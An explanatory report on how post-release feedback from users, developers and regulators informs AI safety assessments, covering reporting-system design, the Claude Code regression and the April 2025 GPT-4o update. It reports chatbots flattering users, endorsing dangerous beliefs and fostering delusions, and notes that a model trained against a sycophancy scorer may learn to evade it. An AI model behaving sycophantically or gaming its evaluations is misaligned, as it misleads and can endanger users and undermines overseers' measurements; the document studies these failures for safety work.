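# Feedback from users, developers and regulators as evidence about the safety of deployed AI products

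## What feedback after release adds to a safety assessment

Feedback on a deployed AI product is what people report about it once it is in use, such as a user's complaint about a chatbot, a programmer's bug report, a hospital's notice to its supplier, a researcher's finding or a regulator's warning. Medicine has collected such reports on drugs, vaccines and devices for decades, because trials before approval involve relatively few, specially selected patients, and a larger and more varied group later takes the drug. Makers of AI products face a similar problem because a general chatbot has no single intended use and its maker can change it overnight.

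A safety assessment is a documented judgement, with supporting evidence, of whether a product is safe enough for a stated use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) draws on safety standards that define risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, so an assessor has to know both what can go wrong and how often it does. One way to set out the judgement is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given setting, with evidence attached to each claim. A company may write a safety assessment that no outside body reviews. Certification, by contrast, is a formal decision by an authorised body that a product meets stated requirements, and the body can later limit, suspend or withdraw the certificate.

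Safety cases entered formal use in the British nuclear industry in 1965, and engineers there and in aviation keep them up to date until a system goes out of service. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise much of the work on safety cases for the most capable AI models for treating them as arguments made only at release. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the argument. Similarly, a year with few complaints can support a claim in a safety case but is not enough to establish it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists data from real operation, such as logs and monitoring records, as one kind of evidence alongside tests and expert judgement.

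### What tests before release leave out

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 experts, calls the difference between test results and real-world behaviour the "evaluation gap". In one study it describes, researchers tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as more reliable models on benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions.

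Who uses a product can matter as much as how well the product performs on its own. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to name possible conditions and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used a large language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), the kind of system behind chatbots. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search. When given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group.

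In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information that the model needed. Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, participants often failed to pick it out from the wrong suggestions beside it. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

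Ordinary tests would have given little warning of this. On exam questions matched to the scenarios, models sometimes scored above 80% where people using them scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated patients, played by another model, and the results only weakly tracked those of real people. The three models are old, and the participants were acting out a scenario rather than describing their own symptoms, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for current chatbots. The more lasting finding is that neither kind of test predicted what real users would do.

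The purposes people use a product for are even harder to cover. Ziosi and colleagues note that a risk assessment has to start with the intended use and then consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse, but that most organisations do not list misuse systematically. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) summarises a related worry from workshops that the US standards agency NIST held in 2025, which is that organisations often do not know whether the people using a system are children, doctors or residents in elder care, even though the answer "changes the stakes".

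Some failures take time to appear. The benchmark *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which covers harmful chatbot behaviour, mainly scores the reply to a single opening message. The paper also reports a search of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, which found 229 exchanges of two to five turns where the opening turn was clean and a violation came later. A test that stopped at the first reply would have passed all of them. Other failures can develop over much longer periods. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes reports on the forum Reddit of people who had developed "spiritual delusions" in their exchanges with ChatGPT, many of them over weeks. OpenAI has since changed ChatGPT to respond better when danger builds up gradually, as announced in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026).

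Tests before release can miss rare harms because they involve too few people. If a harm affects one user in 1,000, a trial with 300 people has about a three-in-four chance of including no cases. Language models can also produce different outputs from the same input, so a product that passes a test once may fail it the next time.

### Who can see what

Information about an AI product in use is spread across the supply chain, as Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) describe in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*. A company that makes a model and also runs the application, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, has the conversations and the dates of every change. When another firm builds the application, that firm receives the users' data. The company hosting the model processes the same data, but its customers expect it not to look at it. When people run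 a freely downloadable model on their own machines, there may be no central log.

Users and people close to them know whether the user followed the advice after the conversation ended, and what happened as a result. A relative may notice a change that the user does not. But neither can tell whether the same thing has happened to many other people, or which change to the software caused it.

Developers who build on a model often run similar tasks through it every day, so they are well placed to notice when its behaviour changes, though they can seldom tell why. A deployer, meaning an organisation such as a hospital or bank that uses another company's AI product, can check the output against its own records and change how its staff use the tool. Dai and colleagues give the example of a hospital system that collects clinicians' comments on an AI scribe, a product that drafts the record of a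 consultation. The hospital cannot repair the scribe, but it can warn its doctors and press the supplier to fix it.

Outside researchers can compare a product's users with a control group, as Bean and colleagues did. No number of complaints can replace that comparison. However, these researchers often have only public data. Regulators can look across companies and compel them to answer questions. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires some providers to monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents. Stein and colleagues warn that where disclosure is voluntary, the companies that share the most may differ from the rest.

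A product's maker has the most information and can fix the product, but Dai and colleagues observe that it can also ignore the feedback it receives.

### Three jobs for feedback

An assessor may use feedback to find a hazard that nobody had thought of, estimate how often a harm occurs, or check whether a fix worked. These uses require very different data.

Revealing a hazard requires the least evidence. One detailed account can show that a failure is possible, or at least worth investigating, even if the person who sent it is unlike the average user and nobody knows how many others used the product. If the account is mistaken, an investigator loses some time. In April 2025, users posted examples of an updated ChatGPT flattering them, endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop their medication. Users and OpenAI could see from such examples that something was wrong without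 knowing how often it happened, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week after releasing it.

To estimate how often a harm occurs, analysts need to know the exposure (the number of uses or users from which reports could have come), the reporting rate (the share of harmful events that anyone reports), and roughly how many reports are mistaken. Dai and colleagues describe a study of posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, in which accounts of using it for therapy, companionship or emotional support grew substantially after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Analysts could have spotted this growth almost as it happened, but without usage data they could not have said what share of all ChatGPT use was for these purposes.

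Checking whether a fix worked requires the same knowledge for the periods before and after it, and some assurance that people's reporting habits did not change in between. They may well change, because news of a fault and its repair can prompt people to report.

Two hypothetical products show how much a count of reports can mislead. Each has 100,000 users, and one in 10,000 unharmed users of each product sends a report by mistake.

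| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who suffer harm | 100 | 50 |
| Share of harmed users who report | 5% | 20% |
| Reports from harmed users | 5 | 10 |
| Mistaken reports | about 10 | about 10 |
| All reports | about 15 | about 20 |

Product B draws more reports than product A but does half the harm. Dividing by the number of users does not help, since both products have equally many. Removing the mistaken reports makes the comparison more misleading, because it leaves 5 reports for A and 10 for B, so B looks twice as dangerous. Only adjusting for reporting rates corrects the ranking. Dividing A's 5 reports by its 5% reporting rate gives 100 harms, and dividing B's 10 by its 20% rate gives 50. In practice, those rates are usually unknown. B's users might report more simply because its report button is easier to find.

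A's 15 reports are enough to discover the hazard, provided someone reads them all and recognises the five relevant ones. If each of A's 100 harmed users decides independently whether to report, the chance that at least one does is above 99%.

Suppose that A's maker halves the harm. The expected count falls from 15 to between 12 and 13. Chance alone can move a count of this size by about four in either direction, so the drop is well within normal variation. If the announcement of the fix also doubles the reporting rate to 10%, the expected count stays at 15, even though the fix has spared 50 people.

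### Reports, logs, monitoring and audits

People report a problem only if they notice it, attribute it to the product, know where to complain and think it worth the trouble. Practitioners at the NIST workshops expected most users to ignore automatic pop-up surveys, and most answers to come from unhappy users.

Usage logs record interactions whether or not anyone is unhappy, so they can show how much a product is used, which reports cannot. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has a system called Clio that groups similar conversations so that analysts can find kinds of use they had not expected. Logs don't record what happens outside the product, however, and Clio's developers acknowledge that it cannot determine what a user intended or measure the full effects on society. Automated monitoring software continuously checks logs, or measures such as error rates, and raises alerts,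 but only for patterns that someone has chosen in advance.

In a random audit, reviewers examine randomly chosen cases for harm. American hospitals offer an unusually clear comparison between this method and ordinary reporting. For HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals*, the inspector general of the US health department had reviewers examine the records of 770 randomly chosen patients in Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, who left hospital in October 2018. About a quarter had been harmed. The inspectors then asked the hospitals which of these events their own systems had picked up. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that they had missed half, often because the event fell outside the staff's narrow definition of harm.

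Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals were no more likely to catch serious events than temporary ones. Of the 94 events they caught, 54% were found through a review of medical records and 40% through real-time monitoring of patients. Systems that depend on staff to file reports may do far worse. An older review, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, estimated that they captured 14% of harm events. The older figure covers only incident reporting and the newer one covers every kind of surveillance, so the two do not show an improvement over time.

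Audits can miss rare harms. A sample of 770 will usually contain no example of a harm that affects one person in 10,000, but a reporting system open to every user might receive a report of it. Audits also depend on records that show the harm. Hospital charts often do, but a chat log may end before any harm has happened.

### From a report to a decision

A report affects a safety assessment in several steps. Someone records it with details such as the product's version and the date. Analysts search the records for a signal, a pattern that justifies investigation but does not yet establish a cause or a rate. Investigators then try to reproduce and explain the problem. Assessors revise the safety assessment based on the findings, and whoever has the authority decides whether to leave the product alone, change it, restrict it or withdraw it. An organisation can also set a trigger in advance,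 a condition under which it must review the assessment or act.

In early 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, had become less capable. Their complaints went through most of these steps, although they concerned the quality of the tool's work rather than injury to anyone. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company began investigating in early March but could not at first tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its employees' own use reproduced the problem. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the same difficulty in August 2025, when the company opened an investigation only after complaints became more frequent and persistent. That investigation uncovered three infrastructure bugs.

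The 2026 investigation found three separate changes that affected different users at different times and together looked like a general decline. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering. It had also meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for more than an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the model continued its work without a record of the reasons behind it. The bug had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test, and Anthropic took over a week to find its cause. The third change was an instruction to keep answers short. It had passed weeks of internal testing, but the complaints led Anthropic to run a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance.

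Anthropic reversed or repaired all three faults between 7 and 20 April and now runs the broader tests on every change to the product's standing instructions. It said that specific, reproducible examples from users made the repairs possible. Its account does not include the number of people affected by each fault.

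## How reports are collected and stored

Reports helped Anthropic repair Claude Code. Whether another report is as useful depends on what the form asks for, who receives the report and which records the recipients keep.

### The aggregated individual reporting framework

Dai and colleagues describe a general design for collecting reports, which they call aggregated individual reporting. The reports all concern the one system being evaluated, such as ChatGPT or a bank's loan algorithm. They come from the system's affected population, which can include people who don't operate it, such as the families of a chatbot's users or the applicants a loan algorithm assesses. An administrator collects the reports and decides how to combine them.

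In Dai and colleagues' framework, people report specific experiences with an AI system, the administrator aggregates the reports over time to learn how the system behaves, and certain results lead to action. Dai and colleagues exclude public databases of AI incidents, which mostly gather news stories about any AI system. They also exclude most bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to find faults, because these usually deal with one fault at a time. They know of no public system for AI in mainstream use that meets their definition.

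Two US government systems show what can be gained by analysing reports together. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank or lender concerned, which must respond, so the process centres on individual cases. Analysts instead use the vaccine reporting system VAERS to look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. Doctors noticed heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination through individual cases, and later analysis of VAERS reports helped show that the risk was concentrated in younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that analysts could have identified this group sooner by breaking the reports down by age and sex from the start.

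### Who runs the system

The administrator can be the product's maker (a first party), an organisation that uses the product (a second party) or an outside body (a third party).

| Administrator | What it knows beyond the reports | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| First party, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT | Usage logs and the date of every update | The product itself, including withdrawing a release |
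| Second party, such as a hospital with an AI scribe | Its own records and how its staff use the tool | Its rules for using the tool, and whether to keep it |
| Third party, such as a charity or regulator | Very little, unless the maker or the law gives it access | Nothing directly, but it can apply public or legal pressure |

Companies close to the user are likely to receive most reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European Commission poll of consumers who had reported problems with products. In the poll, 81% of these consumers had told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and only 10% a government agency. For AI chatbots, the service provider is often also the maker.

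A third party has more freedom to publish what it finds, but may struggle to get a response or stay in operation. In 2020 and 2021 the Mozilla Foundation used a browser extension to collect reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of these videos, and that the problem was worst for people who did not speak English. YouTube commented publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm. Dai and colleagues point out that foundations pay for many outside audits, and that several projects have closed.

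### What a report needs to contain

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws in *FLARE-AI* and consulted 49 experts, including people who file such reports and people who receive them. They found that the systems' forms differ widely, even when they cover similar problems. The fields below are those an assessor is most likely to need later and find missing.

| Field | Question left open without it |
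|---|---|
| Product, exact version and means of access | Which release has the fault, and do other products share it? |
| Date and time of the event | Did the problem start before or after a particular change? |
| Setting, including country and deployer | Does the safety assessment cover this use, and which laws apply? |
| Transcript or steps to reproduce | Did the product behave as described, and can engineers make it happen again? |
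| Harm and severity | Was anyone hurt, and how urgent is the case? |
| Reporter's role and who was affected | Is the account first-hand, and does the harm fall on a particular group? |
| Consent | Who may read the transcript, pass it on or contact the reporter? |

Users often find it hard to say which version of a model they used. Someone who reports a problem with "Claude" may have used any of several models, with or without extended reasoning. They may have reached it on Anthropic's website, through another company's product or through the API, the interface other software uses to send requests to a model. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they needed these details, but most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. The details matter because behaviour can differ even when the model's name is the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit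 of how chatbots reinforce delusions, found differences between the chat product and the API, and between tests of nominally the same model on different dates.

Reports may need two severity ratings, one for harm to individuals and one for harm to society. Academics whom Longpre and colleagues consulted pointed out that flattery or subtle misinformation can look minor in one conversation but do serious damage across society. FLARE-AI, the reporting system the team built, therefore asks about the two kinds of harm separately.

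An investigator reads a report differently depending on the reporter's role. For example, a woman who reports that a chatbot has spent two weeks telling her partner he is a "chosen one" has not seen every message. The reporting form also needs to let her describe a pattern over time, because many harms of this kind involve no single bad reply that she could paste in.

Researchers who regularly file reports warned that long forms would put people off. The forms in the survey range from 7 to 53 fields. FLARE-AI requires six fields and shows up to 30, depending on earlier answers. It also accepts "unknown" as an answer, because a reporter who has to name a model may guess, and a wrong version number can mislead an investigator more than a missing one.

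### What companies ask for today

The first reporting channel most users encounter is a feedback button. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) found that the preset options behind these buttons always covered output quality, such as relevance, accuracy or tone, but only sometimes covered harm or bias. Some products placed a "Report" option apart from the other feedback options. A user who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot may therefore tick "inaccurate", and the company will file the report as a complaint about quality.

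The larger companies also have dedicated forms. Longpre and colleagues accessed the four below between July 2025 and January 2026. HackerOne and Bugcrowd are platforms that handle security reports for companies.

| | Anthropic (HackerOne) | Google (AI bug programme) | OpenAI (Report Content) | OpenAI (Bugcrowd) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main scope | Security vulnerabilities | Security vulnerabilities | Safety incidents | Security vulnerabilities |
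| Required fields | 5 | 8–9 | 6–9 | 4 |
| All fields | 9–20 | 10–12 | 12–15 | 7 |
| Allows anonymity | Yes | No | No | No |
| Process for sharing reports with other organisations | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Route to publication | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Three of the four forms are for security researchers. The only one for ordinary users has no process for sharing reports or publishing them. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors whose models may have the same flaw, even where a sharing process exists.

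OpenAI's *Report Content* form asks for links to the content, any other helpful information and whether the reporter believes the content is illegal. People can also report from inside the product. To report a conversation shared by link, they describe the problem and its type, and OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?* says they do not need to sign in. OpenAI distinguishes between reporting a whole GPT, a customised version of ChatGPT that someone else has built, and reporting one conversation with it. An investigator needs to know which the user meant, because a complaint about the whole GPT may come with no example.

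OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, updated in May 2026, says that the company responds to user reports and combines automated tools with human review. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes a test of the reporting form as it stood in late 2025. The group submitted 20 reports of harmful content and received a response to one. The test was small, and OpenAI may have acted on reports without replying, but the people who sent them had no way to tell whether it had.

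Many smaller companies do less to collect reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the policies of 264 AI vendors on reporting vulnerabilities. They found that 36% had no channel for such reports and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Vendors most often excluded hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions). A company can reasonably exclude these from a programme that pays for security bugs, but it then needs another way to receive reports about them.

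### One report from intake to reply

In this invented case, a pharmacy chain runs a chat assistant built on another company's model. On 3 March the assistant tells a customer that he can safely take ibuprofen with his blood thinner. He takes both and ends up in hospital with a bleeding stomach. On 9 March his daughter reports this through the pharmacy's app and attaches the conversation.

At intake, the pharmacy's system gives the report a number and saves the daughter's wording unaltered. It records the dates of both the event and the report, because the AI product may have been updated in between. Software then looks for personal details and masks the father's name in the copy that analysts will use.

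Two days later a hospital pharmacist reports the same event as the daughter, but in different words. A search for identical text would not link the two reports. Security researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted recommended software that compares meaning instead, but it might also match the daughter's report with one about another customer who received the same advice. A member of staff therefore has to check the dates and circumstances. The daughter's and pharmacist's reports should count as one event, while the other customer's case is a separate event that probably has the same cause.

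The pharmacy should link duplicate reports and keep them all, since each may add information. Wei and Heim give an example from US aviation, where many people report collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7% that other sources had also reported.

An analyst next codes the harm as physical injury and the failure as unsafe medical advice. The two need separate codes because the same advice will leave many customers unharmed, and a system that recorded only injuries would lose the warnings in their reports. Because of the hospital stay, the case moves to the front of the queue before anyone has established whether the assistant's advice caused the bleeding.

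The investigator then uses the session identifier to find the conversation in the pharmacy's logs. Without the identifier, staff might have to search thousands of conversations. The logs contain the assistant's standing instructions and the request it sent to the model's supplier, who can match that request to an exact version of the model. If the pharmacy normally deletes logs after 30 days, someone has to put a hold on these entries at once.

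The investigator needs to read the whole conversation, but an analyst counting cases needs only the codes. The supplier should receive the technical details without the family's contact details, and a public database should receive a short summary. FLARE-AI similarly sends different information to developers and public databases. It also stores each reporter's identity as a one-way hash, a scrambled string that can show when two reports come from the same person. The hash doesn't make reporters fully anonymous, because unless the system adds a secret key, anyone with a list of email addresses can compute their hashes and look for matches.

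The pharmacy also has to decide what to keep after the case closes. It might delete the conversation after a year but keep the codes, the version and the investigator's findings, so that a later assessor can see that the failure has happened before. The record should state whether the case closed because the failure was fixed or because it could not be reproduced. Being unable to reproduce a failure doesn't mean that the report was false. Finally, the pharmacy tells the daughter what it found and changed, as she may be able to say whether the assistant still gives the same advice.

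### When the product changes without notice

If the investigator puts the father's question to the assistant in April and gets a safe answer, the supplier may have changed the model, the failure may be intermittent, or the report may be mistaken. If the March version gave the dangerous advice one time in 20, an investigator who asked it 20 times would have a 36% chance of never seeing the failure. The investigator would need to ask 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The test is informative only if the investigator can still run the March version.

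Users of an online service usually can't see when its version changes, so the product should attach the version to each report automatically. A useful version record covers more than the model's name, because none of the three Claude Code faults lay in the model itself. It also includes the default settings, the surrounding software, the standing instructions, and any safety filters and connected tools.

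A model's maker has to keep old versions available long enough to test reports against them. A deployer such as a pharmacy depends on its supplier for this. If the supplier replaces the model without changing its name, the pharmacy's records may show no change on the day the behaviour changed. A contract could require the supplier to announce changes and let customers stay on a fixed version during an investigation.

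### Transcripts and privacy

A transcript is often the best evidence in a report, but also the most intrusive. For example, if a daughter submits her father's conversation with an AI product, it may reveal his illness and medicines, and she may not have asked him before sending it. Her consent can cover her own contact details, but not his medical history.

A person who files a report may also consent to more than they expect. Users who report content to the French company Mistral AI give it the right to access their input and the model's output to improve its services. Mistral AI's *How can I report harmful or illegal content?* says this right is worldwide and lasts as long as the relevant intellectual property rights. A better form would ask separately for permission to investigate, to share the transcript with a supplier, to use it for other improvements and to publish it, so that a person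 could agree to an investigation and refuse the rest.

Masking personal details helps protect privacy, but can remove the cause of the failure. If the assistant gave bad advice because it misread the customer's age or dose, a copy without those details may not reproduce the problem. The pharmacy could keep the original under tight restrictions until the investigation ends and work from the masked copy wherever possible. Some material should not enter the system. Possessing images of child sexual abuse can be a crime even for someone who wants to report them, so FLARE-AI blocks such reports and directs people to the appropriate authorities.

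FLARE-AI also avoids storing transcripts centrally. By default, reporters create and download the report themselves, then choose whether to send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. An attacker therefore has no central collection to steal, but there may also be no complete set of reports to search for patterns. It is left to the recipients to combine the reports, and each may hold only some of them.

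### Three designs and where they disagree

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) proposes a government reporting system modelled on those for drugs, aviation and cybersecurity. The system would start with a short, clearly defined list of severe events that AI developers must report, and would accept voluntary reports of lesser harms from everyone else. Part of the argument is that private companies hold most of the information about how AI systems perform after release, a claim made in Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief by three of the same researchers.

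Longpre and another group of colleagues proposed a reporting system for outside researchers who find a flaw and have nowhere to report it. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes the proposal, which preceded FLARE-AI. The proposal includes a standard report form and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would tell affected companies about flaws and publicly track their repairs. It would also protect researchers who act in good faith from lawsuits and account bans, since many companies' terms discourage outsiders from probing their models.

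Wei and Heim compare incident reporting in nine US industries and argue that the right design for a reporting system depends on its purpose. A system meant for learning needs people to admit mistakes freely, while one meant to hold companies accountable must be able to penalise them. They find that few systems do both well and suggest building a separate one for each purpose.

Researchers disagree about mandatory reporting. Gailmard and colleagues would combine mandatory and voluntary reports in one scheme, while Longpre and colleagues have built a purely voluntary tool. Wei and Heim see a place for both kinds of reporting but doubt that AI companies would readily take part in a voluntary system.

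The usual model for voluntary reporting is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. It has received more than two million reports since 1975, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator can't use them to punish the people who sent them. When the US railway regulator set up a similar system, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. AI companies may behave more like the railways, because they compete fiercely and already withhold technical details.

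Some evidence also suggests that mandates change what companies do. Wei and Heim cite a study of US states which found that requiring companies to report data breaches to the state's attorney general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10%. The same study shows how a narrow definition can fail, because some states exempted breaches of encrypted data and companies there did not report them even when the thief had also taken the key. The short list of reportable events that Gailmard and colleagues propose would need regular revision to close such gaps.

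Requiring reports only of severe events would still miss most of the useful warnings. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. The most defensible approach therefore seems to be to require reports of severe AI incidents and accept voluntary reports of everything else, whether or not one organisation collects both.

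The designs also differ on confidentiality. Gailmard and colleagues want confidential or anonymous channels, and would spare companies from punishment if they report promptly and have not been wilfully negligent. This safe harbour would protect companies that report their own failures, whereas Longpre and colleagues want one for outsiders who report a company's failures. A law could include either protection without the other. FLARE-AI makes contact details optional but encourages people to give them, since investigators can't question an anonymous reporter. Wei and Heim would decide case by case. They favour offering anonymity to individuals who may fear retaliation, and note that companies reporting under a legal duty usually have to identify themselves.

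The proposals differ most on who should hold the data. Gailmard and colleagues favour having government collect reports centrally, pass each one to the agency responsible for that sector, and release anonymised data to the public. Where a reporting system already exists, as for medical devices, they would extend it to cover AI. Wei and Heim would send mandatory reports to regulators, but see advantages in having an agency with no power to punish run a system for learning from reports. In aviation, for example, NASA collects reports on behalf of the regulator. Longpre and colleagues would let the reporter choose who receives the report.

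Only a body that receives reports about many products can easily see that several share a flaw, which is a reason for some central collection. Separate systems can also add paperwork. Wei and Heim note that 22 US federal agencies have at least 45 requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, some of which overlap. A common format like FLARE-AI's would reduce this paperwork under any of these designs. Several organisations have committed to receiving FLARE-AI's reports, but its developers have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

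## Whether users' ratings track safety

People who would never fill in a reporting form may still click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Companies use these ratings to train new versions of their products and to decide whether to release them. High ratings don't reliably indicate safety, because experiments and records of real conversations show that people sometimes prefer answers that harm them.

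### How companies gather and use ratings

Users choose when to click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, so the conversations they rate are unrepresentative. Anthropic expects people to rate mainly the exchanges that stand out as very helpful or very bad. On Claude.ai, a click also sends Anthropic the full text of the conversation. In a side-by-side comparison, the user instead sees two answers to the same question and picks one.

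Before releasing an update, a company may run an A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new version while everyone else keeps the old one. The company then compares the groups' thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. If it assigns users to the groups at random, the update is the most likely cause of any large difference between them. Complaint counts rarely allow such a clear inference. However, an A/B test based on ratings only shows which version people prefer.

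Ratings enter training through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score, called a reward signal, can combine measures such as correctness, safety and how much users like the answer. Since people can't rate every answer, developers often train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answers people would choose.

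If users like flattery as well as accuracy, training on their ratings will produce more of both, and the extra flattery will then look like an improvement in an A/B test. In the invented example below, users rate 1,000 conversations with each of two versions of a chatbot. In 900 of them, the user has no dangerous belief, and 75% of these users click thumbs-up. In the other 100, the user believes something dangerous, such as that it is safe to stop taking a medicine. Of these users, 60% click thumbs-up if the chatbot corrects them and 80% if it agrees.

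| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous beliefs corrected | 80 | 40 |
| Dangerous beliefs endorsed | 20 | 60 |
| Thumbs-up ratings, out of 1,000 | 739 | 747 |

The new version endorses three times as many dangerous beliefs, but its approval rate rises slightly. To detect the problem, the company needs a measure that doesn't depend on users' approval, such as a doctor's review of its answers about medicines.

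### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update after users complained of flattery. This fault is called sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them excessively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of its two post-mortems, explains that the update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. The update also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

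Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's shorter post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a test that isolated the effect of the ratings.

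*The New York Times* later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that the company tried several candidate versions on users and that one, called HH internally, stood out. The table combines their account with OpenAI's own.

| Check before release | What it covered | Result for the update |
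|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of prompts | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the best-scoring candidates |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |
| Expert testers | How the model came across in conversation | Some said that it felt slightly off |

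OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests the company required before a release measured it. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

The two accounts differ on how clear the experts' warning was. According to OpenAI, its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy. In both accounts, people who had used the model at length warned OpenAI. The company released the update anyway because users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

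OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Users immediately complained in public that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses and praising absurd business ideas, including a café for soggy cereal. Dai and colleagues note that some complaints came from ordinary use and others from deliberate tests of how far the flattery would go. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a full rollback to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

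The public posts may have exposed the problem when the A/B test did not because people outside the conversation could judge the examples. Someone reading a stranger's conversation is not being flattered, and so may find the flattery ridiculous or alarming. This fault was also unusually easy to publicise. Dai and colleagues point out that it seemed to affect all kinds of users and made for funny or shocking posts, whereas a fault that affects a small group may never attract attention.

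OpenAI had received an earlier warning in March, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders got emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. If these people had rated their conversations, they would probably have clicked thumbs-up.

The rollback did not remove all of the flattery. OpenAI described the restored version, from late March, as more balanced, but it was one of the versions Altman had called too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose gains in maths, science and coding.

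### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In its post-mortems, OpenAI promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback and to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would consider inviting volunteers to try some updates early. Most importantly, it said it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if A/B test results were good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' judgement.

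OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports results from the new tests, which scored answers for sycophancy on prompts resembling real use. The most recent GPT-4o model scored 0.145 and GPT-5's standard model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, GPT-5's answers were sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o's for free users and 75% less often for paying users. In October 2025, OpenAI added tests for other risks, including emotional reliance on the chatbot.

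The results from real traffic are the stronger evidence, because OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training GPT-5. If the same scorer was also used to evaluate the model, the model may have learned to avoid the kinds of flattery it detects. Thumbs ratings have the same problem, although a scorer built to detect flattery is a better training target than users' approval.

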